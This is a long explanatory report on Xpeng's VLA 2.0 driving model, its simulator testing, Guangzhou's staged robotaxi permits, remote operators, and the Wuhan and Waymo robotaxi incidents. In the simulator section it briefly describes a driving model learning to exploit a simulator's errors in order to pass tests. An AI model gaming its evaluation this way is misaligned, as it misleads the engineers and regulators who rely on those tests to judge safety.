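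One of the team's examples also shows a risk. In a recorded night drive, the car approached a red light that turned green before it arrived. The older model planned to stop, while the new one planned to continue without braking, as the human driver had. The new plan is smoother if the light changes in time. If it doesn't, the car will brake only if a later plan includes braking, so Xpeng needs to test those cases as carefully as the ones in which the light changes.

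### One model for Level 2 and Level 4

Xpeng told 每日经济新闻, a business newspaper, that consumer cars and the robotaxi can both use VLA 2.0 (孙, 2026, *小鹏汽车第二代VLA大模型已实现L2至L4能力贯通*). Both drive on the same roads and need the same output, a path. For cars with weaker chips, Xpeng makes a smaller version by distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a large one's answers. Level 2 and Level 4 differ in the rest of the system, such as the backups and the limits on where the car may drive.

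Sharing a model with privately owned cars helps the robotaxi because their owners drive in far more places than a small test fleet does. When an owner takes over from the model, a recording can show both a scene that the model handled badly and how a person dealt with it.

Good assisted driving depends on both the model and the human driver. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model makes a potentially fatal mistake once every 10,000 kilometres and the driver catches 99 out of 100. The car then crashes once every million kilometres. Without the driver, it would crash every 10,000 kilometres, which is every 50 days for a taxi covering 200 kilometres a day. The same reasoning applies to any system whose supervisor catches most of its rare failures.

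On minor roads, drivers of Xpeng's consumer cars took over 28% less often per 100 kilometres after the company released the smaller version of VLA 2.0, TechWeb reported. The rate of accident claims across the brand has fallen by 13.93% since VLA 2.0 came out. The 28% drop doesn't show how often drivers still take over, and the claims rate leaves out crashes they prevented. Some takeovers are also unnecessary, because a nervous driver may brake when the car was about to brake itself.

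In May, after a small test fleet had spent five months on the road, only in Guangzhou, Xpeng made the much stronger claim that this had "fully validated" that VLA 2.0 was capable of Level 4, according to 新浪汽车's *小鹏:以小鹏GX为原型车的路测车队,已经充分验证第二代VLA具备实现L4 级的自动驾驶能力* (2026). The same month, the X-Foresight paper named VLA 2.0 as an example of the vision-language-action approach and said that such models "remain fundamentally reactive" and struggle to anticipate collisions.

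The researchers had a reason to stress the faults of existing models because they were presenting an improved one. Xpeng also added their prediction method to VLA 2.0 in August, around the time it began testing with an empty driver's seat. Still, the May claim went too far. In August Xpeng itself called those tests the start of a "key" stage of validation, which it would not have needed if the fleet had already settled the question.

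### Replaying recorded drives

The simplest way to test a driving model is to feed it a recorded drive and compare its planned path with the one the human driver took. This lets engineers use thousands of clips, include dangerous situations without endangering anyone, and give every new version the same test.

The recording can't respond to the model, however, so if the model brakes, the next image still comes from a car that kept going. Every frame also puts the car back where the human had driven it, so small errors don't accumulate. A model that drifts five centimetres towards the kerb each second may look fine frame by frame but hit the kerb after 20 seconds of real driving.

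The human's path isn't always the best one either. In one drive the X-World team used, the driver waited behind a car that turned out to be parked. A model that sensibly went round it would score poorly. Engineers can rebuild the scene in three dimensions and show it from other positions, but the team found that this doesn't work when the model changes lanes or strays far from the recorded route.

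### Driving in a generated world

X-World is a learned simulator, also called a world model. Given recent images from the car's seven cameras and the car's next actions, it generates the video the cameras would record if the car took those actions. The driving model uses that video to plan its next actions, and X-World then generates the video that would follow. Because this cycle repeats, errors can add up as they would on the road.

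Engineers can also change the scene. The team took an uneventful recording and added a cyclist riding out from behind a black car, and the driving model stopped in time. Nobody could responsibly run this test with a real cyclist, but one example that the team chose can't show how often the car would stop.

In November Xpeng's researchers presented an improved version of the simulator in *X-World 1.6* (2026). Reviewers compared how faithfully it and the first version reproduced known failures of the driving model. The new version did better in 19% of cases, about equally well in 77.4% and worse in 3.6%. This is progress, but the comparison doesn't show how many failures either version reproduces. If the first version missed half of them, the new one could do "equally well" by missing the same ones.

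The simulated drives are also short and take a lot of computing. *ZYT-World* (2026), which presents a competing simulator, lists the first X-World as unable to run for minutes at a time. The new version can run for more than 30 seconds, but it may not reproduce a street accurately after something has blocked the view for a while. On a server with four AI chips, X-World 1.6 generates about 1.3 sets of camera images a second. Each second of driving requires 12 sets, so that server would need more than nine hours to simulate one hour of driving.

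A more serious gap for a camera-only car is that the simulator has probably had too few examples to imitate a camera dazzled by low sun, one of the conditions most likely to cause such a car trouble. The X-World 1.6 team removed training clips with dirty or blocked lenses, overexposed images and strong colour casts, while trying to keep fog, rain and darkness. This makes sense for a simulator that should produce clear pictures, but Xpeng will have to test for glare and mud in some other way.

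Other road users may also behave unrealistically in simulation. If engineers fix another car's path in advance, it won't brake when the robotaxi cuts in. If the simulator generates the car's movements instead, the car will behave as cars usually did in the recordings, so reckless driving is less likely to appear.

Xpeng also trains driving models in the simulator, which makes the simulator less reliable as a test. A model can learn to exploit the simulator's errors, for instance by driving through a gap that would be too narrow in reality, and then pass a test that contains the same error. Testing in a separate simulator, or on scenes that the engineers kept out of training, would give a more reliable result.

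### Testing on real roads

Road tests include conditions the simulator leaves out, such as wet brakes, worn tyres, real glare and people who react to the car. The X-World 1.6 team reported that Xpeng's road testers noticed better driving from models trained in the simulator, but published no figures. Testers who know they are riding in a new version may expect it to be better, so a blind comparison would be more convincing.

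The most dangerous situations rarely occur on real roads, and engineers can't repeat one exactly to check a fix. Road test results also depend on where and when the cars drive. By May, Xpeng's fleet had tested only in Guangzhou, where it almost never snows, so its results can't show how the car would handle snow.

A safety operator in the driver's seat makes the tests safer, but when the operator brakes for a pedestrian, for example, nobody learns whether the car would have stopped by itself. Engineers can continue the scene in a simulator from the moment before the operator intervened, but the result is reliable only if the simulator is accurate. Separately, they need statistics to judge how many kilometres without a serious crash would be enough.

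### The claim of faster training

On 25 November Xpeng announced that training was 10 to 12 times faster starting with version 6.4.0 of VLA 2.0. TechWeb called the method autonomous closed-loop training by AI agents, which seems to mean that AI software runs the cycle of training, checking and retraining with less human involvement. Engineers also use "closed-loop" for training in a simulator, but TechWeb's description doesn't necessarily refer to that.

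Neither TechWeb nor Monika reported a baseline or exactly what Xpeng had timed. For example, suppose finding a fault, collecting examples, retraining the model and testing it takes 30 days, including ten for retraining. Making the whole cycle ten times faster would cut it to three days, while making only the retraining ten times faster would cut it to 21.

Xpeng's papers report smaller gains with clear baselines. The X-Foresight team cut the time for one training step from 24.5 to 15.4 seconds by changing how the network compares tokens. Five people on the X-World 1.6 team checked 150 generated videos in one day instead of two by having an AI system mark likely errors first. Several such improvements could multiply into a tenfold gain, but Xpeng hasn't shown that they did.

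Faster training would help Xpeng fix known faults sooner. It would also produce more versions, each of which would need testing because a change that improves one kind of driving can make another worse. Training the X-Foresight model to predict further ahead reduced collision failures from 0.263% to 0.245% but made the comfort score about 4% worse. If Xpeng retrains the model every few days and tests it on the road for months, most of its road results will come from versions it no longer uses.

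### What VLT would add

Xpeng plans to give the robotaxi a second model, VLT, before any of its consumer cars. 快科技 reported that VLT handles reasoning and task planning in situations that need several steps of judgement. For example, if a lorry is unloading in a narrow street, VLA can stop behind it, and VLT could then determine whether to wait, go round or take another street.

The XCoT-VLA team listed three weaknesses in its own model: it is poor at negotiating with other road users, is sensitive to errors in perceiving traffic rules, and brought smaller gains in the comfort of accelerating and braking. VLT might help with negotiation, for example when two cars meet where only one can pass. It would help less with misread traffic rules, because careful reasoning still leads to the wrong action if the system has mistaken a red light for a green one.

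Reasoning also takes time, so Xpeng divides the work into three levels. System 2 reasons and plans tasks. System 1, which includes VLA, chooses actions, and System 0 controls the car from moment to moment. VLT appears to belong to System 2. When a child runs into the road, VLA has to respond without waiting for VLT.

VLT is therefore more likely to reduce the number of stranded cars than the number of sudden collisions. Xpeng could demonstrate this by publishing how many requests for remote help its cars send per 1,000 kilometres, before and after adding VLT. On 25 November Xpeng presented VLT as a future addition, so the first trials with an empty driver's seat probably took place without it.

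## Getting the permits in Guangzhou

Xpeng needs permission to run its self-driving cars on public roads, which in China comes mostly from cities. Guangzhou grants it in stages, starting with tests that keep an employee at the wheel. Xpeng has begun this process twice, with an earlier car in 2022 and with the GX robotaxi in January 2026.

### How the city's rules developed

Guangzhou began regular road tests between 2017 and 2019. In 2020 and 2021 it published China's first guidance on remote-driving tests. The country's first commercial licence for a robotaxi service followed between 2022 and 2024, in the Nansha district. *从载人到载物，广州以监管创新激活无人驾驶装备产业* (蒋臻, 2026) reports this history from a speech by Liu Bing, who heads the company that manages the city's public transport data.

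Running cars with an empty driver's seat is new for Xpeng, but Guangzhou already allowed tests of this kind by 2021. In their drafting notes for that year's testing rules, national ministries named Guangzhou and Changsha as cities that allowed them. Some companies held remote-testing permits by then.

Guangzhou's transport, industry and police bureaus review permit applications together. They jointly issued guidance on road testing in 2020, according to the city government's gazette. A city regulation that took effect on 28 February 2025 gives testing, operation and commercial use a legal basis. *Pony.ai launches robotaxi routes in Guangzhou* (Qiu, 2025) reported the regulation shortly before it took effect. In September 2025 the city added detailed measures for road tests and demonstrations, which also cover driverless delivery vehicles.

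*场景供给再扩容，覆盖全赛道！广州加速冲刺万亿“智车之城”* (夏嘉雯, 2026) reported that by July 2026 Guangzhou had opened 1,375 roads to testing, totalling about 2,660 kilometres. Twenty companies had driven 26.33 million kilometres of tests there. The ministries' notes had put the total for all of China at just over 2 million. Officials in Guangzhou have seen far more automated driving than most regulators, which should help them recognise a weak application.

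### The stages and their conditions

Liu said the city proceeds in stages, from testing to demonstration to operation. Xpeng's permits divide the process into smaller steps.

| Stage | What the company may do | Driver's seat | Xpeng's permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road testing | Test the automated system on roads open to testing | Safety operator | G9 in October 2022; GX in January 2026 |
| Testing with passengers | Carry people during tests | Safety operator, unless the company also has a remote-testing permit | G9 in April 2023; none listed for the GX |
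| Remote testing | Test on certain roads without a safety operator at the wheel | Empty | GX in August 2026 |
| Demonstration operation | Try out a taxi service with the public | Unclear for Xpeng's permit | GX, announced on 26 October 2026 |
| Commercial service | Run a regular paid service | Occupied or empty, as Pony.ai's service in Nansha has shown | None yet |

A car has to pass tests on a closed site before it reaches the first of these stages. Xpeng's robotaxi passed tests run by a third party, according to *XPeng Chairman* (Zhang and Xing, 2026). Engineers there can push a dummy pedestrian in front of the car as often as they like, but they can't reproduce a wet evening rush hour, so the next stage takes place in traffic.

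Cities differ in how much driving they require before relaxing the conditions. Chongqing, in western China, set its requirements for motorway tests in June 2026, as 视界网's *重庆智能网联汽车高速公路测试新规实施* (2026) reported. Each Level 4 car must already have driven 10,000 kilometres safely, which is enough to expose common faults but not rare ones. A batch of Level 3 cars needs only 2,000 kilometres in total. The Level 4 car then drives with one escort car in front and another behind, later with only the rear escort, and finally alone.

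Nanjing, in eastern China, shows what an application can contain. To carry passengers in a demonstration, a company there must submit complete records of its tests on the roads concerned, a risk analysis, and proof that the cars match the ones it tested. A company with a remote-control platform also needs a cybersecurity assessment. Nanjing's list of application documents requires accident insurance or a guarantee of at least 5 million yuan (about $700,000) per car, on top of compulsory insurance. Passengers need separate cover of at least 1 million yuan per seat or per person.

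Guangzhou sets its own conditions, which may be stricter or looser than those of Chongqing and Nanjing. One measure it publishes is the average distance between disengagements. Xinhua's *广州发布第三批示范应用场景目录！覆盖智能网联全赛道场景* (2026) defines a disengagement as any time a person takes over or the system switches itself off. If a car covers 1,000 kilometres in automated mode with four disengagements, its average is 250 kilometres.

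The city has used this average since 2023 as a threshold in its catalogue of demonstration projects, which is separate from the permit rules but gives companies access to subsidies of up to 10 million yuan. The city's industry bureau (广州市工业和信息化局, 2023) required robotaxis to average at least 40 kilometres between takeovers, with the system doing at least 90% of the driving. A taxi covering 200 kilometres a day could meet that standard with five takeovers daily, so meeting it did not justify removing the driver.

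The best results have since far exceeded that threshold. In 2025, the best average on one class of ordinary road was 96,484 kilometres between disengagements, or one every 16 months for the same taxi. A year earlier, the best was about 1,450 kilometres. The city raised its requirements in the 2026 catalogue. The 2025 figure can't be used to judge Xpeng, because it was published without the company's name or the number of cars, and Xpeng's GX didn't begin road tests until 2026.

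### Why Xpeng had to start again

Xpeng obtained its first Guangzhou road-test permit in October 2022 for the G9, an SUV it was already mass-producing. It received a permit to test with passengers in April 2023. Xpeng then changed its approach to automated driving so thoroughly that the next robotaxi had to begin road testing from scratch, Zhang and Xing reported.

The restart makes sense as a safety measure because a test record describes how one combination of car and software behaved, and the GX has different hardware and a different driving model. For the same reason, Nanjing requires proof that the demonstration car matches the test car. In the three years since the G9 permits, Xpeng gained experience running tests and dealing with officials, but little evidence about how the GX would drive.

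The second attempt was faster: the GX went from a road-test permit to a demonstration permit in about nine months. In between, it received a remote-testing permit that covered only what 快科技 called "relevant roads", not the whole city.

The G9 had a permit to test with passengers, but neither 快科技 nor Gasgoo's *XPENG YOYO Secures L4 Autonomous Driving Demo Permit* (2026) lists one among Xpeng's milestones for the GX. Employees were already riding in the GX in July, and Xpeng handed out invitation codes more than two weeks before it announced the demonstration permit. Xpeng may have received a passenger-testing permit without announcing it, or the 2025 measures may have merged that stage with another. Xpeng is less likely to have carried passengers without permission, since it publicised the rides in the city whose approval it was seeking.

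In March, He Xiaopeng said a test car had completed an entire trip with nobody in the driver's seat, including picking up passengers and billing them. But Xpeng had no permit for such tests on public roads until August.

The trip probably took place on a closed site. The 2021 draft of the national testing rules defines road testing as testing on roads that ordinary traffic uses, and treats enclosed test sites separately. Xpeng had just passed its third-party site tests, so it had access to one. A less likely explanation is that someone sat in the driver's seat without touching the controls and the trip was misdescribed. Either way, Xpeng had connected the driving system to the booking and payment software by March, but the trip doesn't show that empty-seat driving on public roads began half a year earlier.

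### What the October permit allows

The permit's full name is 应用示范运营资格, roughly "qualification for applied demonstration operation". It lets Xpeng offer Level 4 rides throughout Guangzhou. This area is unusually large for a newcomer. *小鹏获批广州全域L4级Robotaxi示范运营资质* (郑, 2026) reports that most companies hold test permits for only part of a city.

"Throughout Guangzhou" most likely means that Xpeng may use any road the city has opened to self-driving cars, rather than every street or only the roads in a single district. In July the city's test roads were in eight of its 11 districts and in the airport economic zone, and the national draft limits demonstrations to designated roads. Xpeng could still run trips that cross district boundaries, which *XPENG receives approval for citywide L4 Robotaxi demonstration operations in Guangzhou* (Monika, 2026) lists among the things the company wants to practise.

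Xpeng also plans to use the demonstration to check how it dispatches cars, picks up passengers and handles unusual events, and what the service costs, 凤凰网科技 reported. Even a car that drives perfectly can provide poor service if it waits across a six-lane road from its passenger. Before the service grows, officials can also see how the company deals with an ill passenger or a door left open.

Guangzhou appears to allow fares at this stage. Passengers pay for Pony.ai's routes to the airport and the main railway station, which Qiu described as a demonstration operation. Newsgd's *Self-driving taxis hit Guangzhou streets with airport and train station routes* reports that a trip from the city centre to the airport cost about 76.6 yuan, slightly less than ordinary ride-hailing. Xpeng could therefore probably charge too, unless its permit contains an undisclosed restriction.

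It is less clear whether the permit also covers rides with an empty driver's seat. Gasgoo reports both the citywide permit and the completed remote tests but doesn't connect them. If the October permit does cover such rides, Xpeng could offer them anywhere in the service area once it felt ready.

Xpeng's plan suggests that its permit, which covers the whole city, doesn't allow it to run cars with an empty driver's seat everywhere. The company intends to begin demonstration operation without a driver only in some areas, and in August it needed a separate qualification to test that way. Detailed rules in Wuxi, a city near Shanghai, show how permission can depend on whether an automated car has a driver. Wuxi divides testing, demonstration and trial commercial operation into versions with and without a driver, and companies must work through them in order. Cars with a driver may apply for roads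 anywhere in the city, while those without one must stay in designated areas.

A similar division in Guangzhou would explain Xpeng's announcements. The October permit would cover the whole city with a safety operator at the wheel, and each area with an empty driver's seat would need further approval. But a cautious company might also choose to start in a few areas, so Xpeng's plan to do so doesn't prove that the city requires separate approvals. The permit's wording would show whether it does, and Xpeng could publish it without revealing anything about its technology.

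The remote-testing permit might have been enough for the passenger trials announced in November if the passengers were employees. If they were members of the public, Xpeng presumably needed permission to carry them with the driver's seat empty.

### National rules and liability

The national ministries for industry, public security and transport oversee road tests and demonstrations. Under the 2021 draft, they coordinate the work and publish information, while provinces and cities write the detailed rules and decide on applications. So Xpeng deals mainly with Guangzhou, and a permit there doesn't automatically let it operate in Beijing. The barriers are lower within its own region, where Guangzhou, Shenzhen, Zhuhai, Foshan, Dongguan and Zhongshan began recognising one another's test qualifications in January 2026.

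The housing ministry joins the other three ministries in a separate national pilot for approving automated cars as products and letting them use the roads. Their 2023 guide, *智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点实施指南（试行）*, requires manufacturers to have full-time specialists in several kinds of safety. Some work on failures, such as a broken steering motor. Others work on cases where every part works but the system still makes a dangerous mistake, such as when low sun blinds a camera.

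China has also adopted a binding national standard, "Safety requirements for automated driving systems". On 4 August 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV reported that the government had published the final version. The standard applies from July 2027, according to 中财网's *小鹏获广州全域Robotaxi运营权 制度红利加速商业化落地* (2026), a short summary of brokers' research. The June draft gave the same date.

The standard becomes binding partway through Xpeng's plans for 2027. If the company removes its last on-site safety operators early in the year, it will do so before that date, while YOYO-01, the purpose-built robotaxi, may arrive afterward. A binding standard sets the same minimum for every manufacturer, whereas permit requirements can differ between cities. Guangzhou would still need to check how cars handle local conditions, because a car that passes a national test may struggle with the city's electric scooters.

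The ministries also changed the testing rules in November. The new version simplifies the approval of tests and sets out in more detail how companies must store data, handle accidents and monitor cars remotely, according to *国内智能网联汽车道路测试管理细则更新 加快 L3 级自动驾驶试点落地*, a copy on the local site 焦作网 of a report credited to the Xinhua news agency. The report focuses on Level 3, so the effect on robotaxis is uncertain.

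Responsibility for a crash is easiest to assign during testing, because the 2021 draft defines the applicant as the organisation that arranges the tests and takes responsibility for them. A cyclist injured by a GX during Xpeng's tests would have an obvious company to pursue. Insurance would help pay the claim, but someone would still have to establish whether the car was at fault. Most of the evidence would be in recordings that Xpeng controls, so the data storage rules matter as much to the cyclist as to the regulator.

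Liability becomes more complicated when another company runs the taxis, as Xpeng intends. The operator might blame the driving model, while Xpeng might blame a dirty camera that the operator should have cleaned. Nanjing requires companies that apply jointly to submit an agreement on who bears responsibility for accidents. This can settle which company ultimately pays, but an injured person shouldn't have to wait for compensation while the companies argue.

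National traffic law may eventually provide a clearer answer. A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law adds a chapter on automated driving, 中财网 reported at the end of October. Until the revision becomes law, a crash with nobody in the driver's seat falls under rules written for human drivers.

### How good a check the permits are

The best argument for staged permits is that they limit the damage from unforeseen mistakes. If steam rising from a drain always made the driving model stop the car, having a safety operator at the wheel would limit the result to a short delay and an entry in the test record. The same fault in several hundred empty cars could block roads across the city. Liu argued that gradual opening also keeps the number of vehicles within what the authorities can supervise.

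The stages work only if officials are willing to hold a company back, and in Guangzhou they have reasons not to. The industry bureau helps to supervise automated cars, but it also promotes them. In its 2026 catalogue, the bureau invites companies to set up projects in the city, offers subsidies and promotes the goal of a car industry worth a trillion yuan. That goal depends on local manufacturers, including Xpeng. Liu thinks strict rules attract good companies because they make the path predictable. That may be right, but Liu's own organisation works within the system.

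The police and transport bureaus provide some balance, since they have to deal with the consequences of a bad decision. The city also runs a safety monitoring platform, so officials may know much more about Xpeng's cars than the public does. The permit is therefore evidence that people outside the company have examined its application, but it's hard to know how much weight to give it because the October announcements included no figures for test mileage, disengagements or crashes.

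Software updates are another weakness. Xpeng changed its driving model in August, the same month it obtained the remote-testing permit, and it wants to train new versions faster. Even if the city checks that a car's brakes are unchanged, a new model may make the car drive differently. Xpeng could never improve the service if every update sent it back to the first stage, but if no update required new tests, the permit would eventually cover a system that nobody at the city had examined. A sensible rule would require the company to report major changes and repeat a fixed set of tests after each one.

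California also grants permits in stages but publishes more of the evidence. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers and when it may charge them. The motor vehicle department has for years published crash reports and annual test figures under each company's name.

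Those figures are imperfect because companies have counted disengagements differently. But a reader in California can look up a company's crash and read what happened, while Guangzhou's best disengagement figure doesn't identify the company. Guangzhou could provide much of this missing information by publishing each company's mileage, crashes and disengagements whenever it grants a new permit. Xpeng already has to keep such records, so the extra work would be small.

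## Moving the safety operator out of the car

Xpeng can empty the driver's seat by moving the safety operator to the front passenger seat or to a remote centre. It can also use the passenger seat first and the remote centre later, as its confidence grows. An operator in either place can do less than one at the wheel, so the car has to handle more on its own.

### Behind the wheel

An operator in the driver's seat can see the road directly, hear a siren, feel the tyres slip, and reach the steering wheel and pedals. An attentive person can start braking in about a second, but some failures are faster. If a car doing 60 km/h has 75 centimetres to spare on each side of its lane and suddenly veers by five degrees, it crosses the line in half a second.

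Operators also get bored. On the first internal ride in July, He Xiaopeng sat in the second row and watched whether the safety operator would take over. In the transcript *Xpeng’s First Robotaxi Ride in Closed Beta* (2026), he says the operator "never moved a muscle". That is a good sign about the car on one short trip, but an operator who has had nothing to do for weeks may need much longer than a second to notice that this time the car isn't going to stop.

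He added that government rules required a phase with staff on board before Xpeng could remove them.

### In the front passenger seat

An operator in the front passenger seat can see the road almost as well as one in the driver's seat. They can spot a cyclist the car has missed and need the same second or so to react, but they can't reach the driver's pedals. A company can fit a stop button or a second brake pedal, like a driving instructor's. Xpeng hasn't said whether its cars have either.

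An operator with a button or a brake can stop the car but can't steer it properly. Stopping is enough if the car is about to hit something ahead, but may not be if it drifts into the oncoming lane, where it would stop in front of traffic. Someone at the wheel would steer back. A hard stop is also dangerous with a lorry close behind. Emptying the driver's seat therefore removes protection, even when an employee is sitting next to it.

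But that employee can still solve most of the problems that follow a stop. If the car gets stuck behind a broken-down bus, the operator can climb into the driver's seat and drive away, because the GX still has manual controls. The operator can also reassure a passenger or talk to a police officer. A company that relies on this doesn't yet have a driverless service, because it still needs an employee for every car and hasn't shown that it can rescue a stranded car with none of its staff nearby.

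### At a remote desk

A remote operator watches the road through the same cameras that Xpeng's driving model relies on. If low sun or mud causes the model to miss a pedestrian, the operator will probably miss the pedestrian too. An employee in the passenger seat could look through the windshield instead and lower the visor to block the sun.

Distance also adds delay. If the video takes 0.2 seconds to reach the desk and a command takes 0.1 seconds to get back, a car moving at 60 km/h travels five metres during the delay, on top of the 17 metres it covers while the operator reacts. This assumes that the operator is already watching the right car. An operator who has just been helping another car might need ten seconds to understand the scene, by which time the car would have gone nearly 170 metres.

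Xpeng can't rely on remote operators to prevent sudden collisions. They are more useful once a car has stopped or when a problem develops slowly, such as police preparing to close a street.

Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that the remote-testing permit Xpeng announced on 27 August covers Guangzhou's class one, two and three test roads. The classes refer to types of road, not levels of automation.

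### Advising the car or driving it

When remote staff advise a car, it keeps driving itself. If a lorry blocks its way, the car sends its camera images to the centre and asks for help. An employee selects a route round the lorry, and the car waits for a gap in the oncoming traffic before taking it. If the connection drops halfway, the car's own model keeps steering. A slow reply delays the passenger but doesn't make the driving more dangerous.

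Advice works only if the car can act on it. If the car's model mistakes a puddle for a deep hole, the car may not cross it, however often an employee approves the route. The employee can also be wrong. For example, a parked van may hide a cyclist from the cameras, and then only the car's own checks protect the cyclist.

Remote driving can be used when the car's driving model can't handle a situation. The employee steers, accelerates and brakes from the desk, and the car carries out the commands it receives over a mobile link. But any delay affects the driving. During a 0.3-second delay, the car travels five metres at 60 km/h but less than one metre at 10 km/h, so remote driving makes sense only at low speed. If the picture freezes, the car has to detect the failure and stop without help.

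Someone who broke into a remote-driving system could also steer the cars, rather than only mislead them, as they could by breaking into an advice system. This is a good reason for Nanjing's rule that companies must have the cybersecurity of any remote-control platform assessed.

### What Xpeng's "cloud takeover" can do

Xpeng's public statements don't make clear whether its staff can drive the cars remotely. On a call with investors on 24 August, He Xiaopeng used the term 云端接管, or "cloud takeover", as quoted in 第一财经's *何小鹏：目标在明年实现Robotaxi无安全员载客运营；组建BD团队加速物理AI商业化* (2026). 接管 is also the usual word for a safety operator taking the wheel. Gasgoo's *XPENG Robotaxi completes over 2,000 internal tests in Guangzhou* (2026) calls the system a "cloud-based intervention platform", a looser phrase that could cover a remote stop button.

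Three days after the call, *已实现L2至L4能力贯通！小鹏官宣进入主驾无人关键道路验证* (实时速报, 2026) reported that the operator would leave the driver's seat and that the cloud platform would provide "remote monitoring and takeover". Only an article from 车友歇脚处 describes something that sounds like advice. It says the cloud assists the car's decisions, but it is AI-generated and too unreliable to be strong evidence.

Xpeng's staff can probably take direct control of the car in at least some situations, because the wording suggests it and Guangzhou has had guidance on remote-driving tests for years. But "takeover" could also mean that an employee orders the car to pull over and the car does the steering. A photograph of an operator's desk would nearly settle the matter by showing whether it has a steering wheel and pedals, which staff would need only if they drive the car themselves.

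He Xiaopeng wants the cars to need remote help only rarely. During the July ride, the car got past two illegally parked vehicles by itself. He said that when he had tried robotaxis in Silicon Valley, staff in the cloud had mostly dealt with such situations, especially for what he called the previous generation of robotaxis, represented by Waymo. But getting past two parked vehicles on a route near Xpeng's headquarters is a modest test. The company would need to count requests for help across the whole fleet, because their frequency determines how many people it has to employ.

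### How many cars one person can serve

If each car requests help *h* times per hour of driving and each request takes *m* minutes, one person can serve at most 60/(*h* × *m*) cars. With two requests an hour at three minutes each, the limit is 60/6, or ten cars. If improvements to the cars cut requests to one every two hours, the limit would be 40.

In practice the number is lower, because some requests come in at the same time. Suppose requests arrive at random and vary in length around the three-minute average. With one operator for eight cars, the average wait would be a little over three minutes. If ten operators shared 80 cars, the ratio would be the same, but the average wait would fall to about 12 seconds because one of them would usually be free. A company with a small fleet therefore needs more remote staff per car to keep waits as short.

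The formula also assumes that operators act only when a car sends a request. If Xpeng has someone watching each car all the time, which "remote monitoring" could mean, it still needs one operator per car and has only moved the job to an office.

The more serious problem is that a single event can leave many cars needing help at once. If a flood or power cut affected all 80 cars, the ten operators would need 24 minutes to deal with them, and many of the cars would block roads while they waited. More operators would shorten the queue, but they still couldn't help a car they were unable to reach.

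### The Wuhan stoppage

On 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, a city in central China. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). At least 100 cars stopped, a traffic police officer said in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Apollo Go had around 1,000 cars in the city.

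*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes one passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. His 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. The app still showed the trip as active, and after about half an hour, an automated message in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. Lu could have opened the doors, but he stayed inside because of the traffic.

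Lu also filmed himself trying to call for help from the rear-seat screen. His calls were repeatedly cut off, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. He told the outlet that large trucks were speeding past on both sides. An operator in the car could at least have explained what was happening and perhaps moved the car off the road.

Police reported no injuries, though online videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars. The police attributed the stoppage to a suspected "system failure", a term that covers many possible causes. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with the company's central system than suffered a fault in their driving software. Zhu was judging from outside the company, but the automated message and the number of cars affected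 both fit this explanation.

If Zhu is right, the cars' own equipment was working and they should have been able to pull over. A company may reasonably want a car to end its trip when it loses its connection, because the car can no longer get help. But stopping in a live lane endangers everyone behind, and the lost connection also cuts off the staff who could move the car. A second mobile network would help if the first one failed, but not if the fault lay in the servers that both networks connect to.

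The national authorities suspended new Level 4 licences and told local governments to tighten their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). They also stopped companies from expanding their fleets or starting new test projects. These measures applied to Baidu's competitors too. Smy (2026), in *China suspends robotaxi permits after mass outage*, reported that Apollo Go was suspended during the investigation. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) noted that Waymo had suffered a similar but less dramatic outage in San Francisco.

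Xpeng received its remote-testing permit about four months after news of the suspension. By then the authorities had either lifted the suspension or allowed exceptions. To show that it has learned from what happened in Wuhan, Xpeng could cut the connection to several moving cars on a closed site and film where they stop.

### The California freeway closure

The cars in Wuhan stopped too soon, while Waymo's cars in California failed to stop where they should have. On 5 November 2026, three of them entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, as the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reported. An officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo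 Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

Remote assistance is poorly suited to this kind of mistake. A car that recognises a closure can stop and alert remote staff, but one that mistakes it for an open road would drive on without alerting them. Staff might notice if they were watching the video at that moment, but they would have little time to react at freeway speed. An attentive person at the wheel would have seen the closure and braked. Three cars entered it, which shows how a fault in shared software can affect several vehicles, whereas three human drivers would be less likely to make the same mistake.

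Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May, and in June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed freeway work zones. It later resumed the rides. California's Department of Motor Vehicles concluded that the earlier corrections hadn't solved the problem, and on 11 November it changed Waymo's permit to ban driverless operation and testing on all the state's freeways. The department called the operations an "imminent hazard" to public safety.

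Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions. It also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, where the California order doesn't apply, but kept running on ordinary streets. To resume freeway rides, it has to show the department that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The department set no timetable.

Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, Potter reported. So the operator has returned to the driver's seat, but only on roads where Waymo can't yet do without one. Xpeng could do the same with the GX. Guangzhou could also require this without closing the whole service, if it learned of the mistakes early enough.

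California had already tightened its rules in April. According to Sierra Daily News, the new rules set standards for remote operations staff and let local emergency officials declare temporary zones that automated cars must leave or avoid. This should help when firefighters need a clear street, but a car that has lost its connection, as the cars in Wuhan may have, can't receive the order to leave.

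### From "early 2027" to 2027

In May, Xpeng aimed to do without an "on-site safety officer" by early 2027. *XPeng CEO He Xiaopeng takes first internal Robotaxi test ride* (Alvarez, 2026) still gave that date in July, but may have been repeating the earlier statement. In its English results release on 24 August, Xpeng changed the target to "without a safety driver by 2027".

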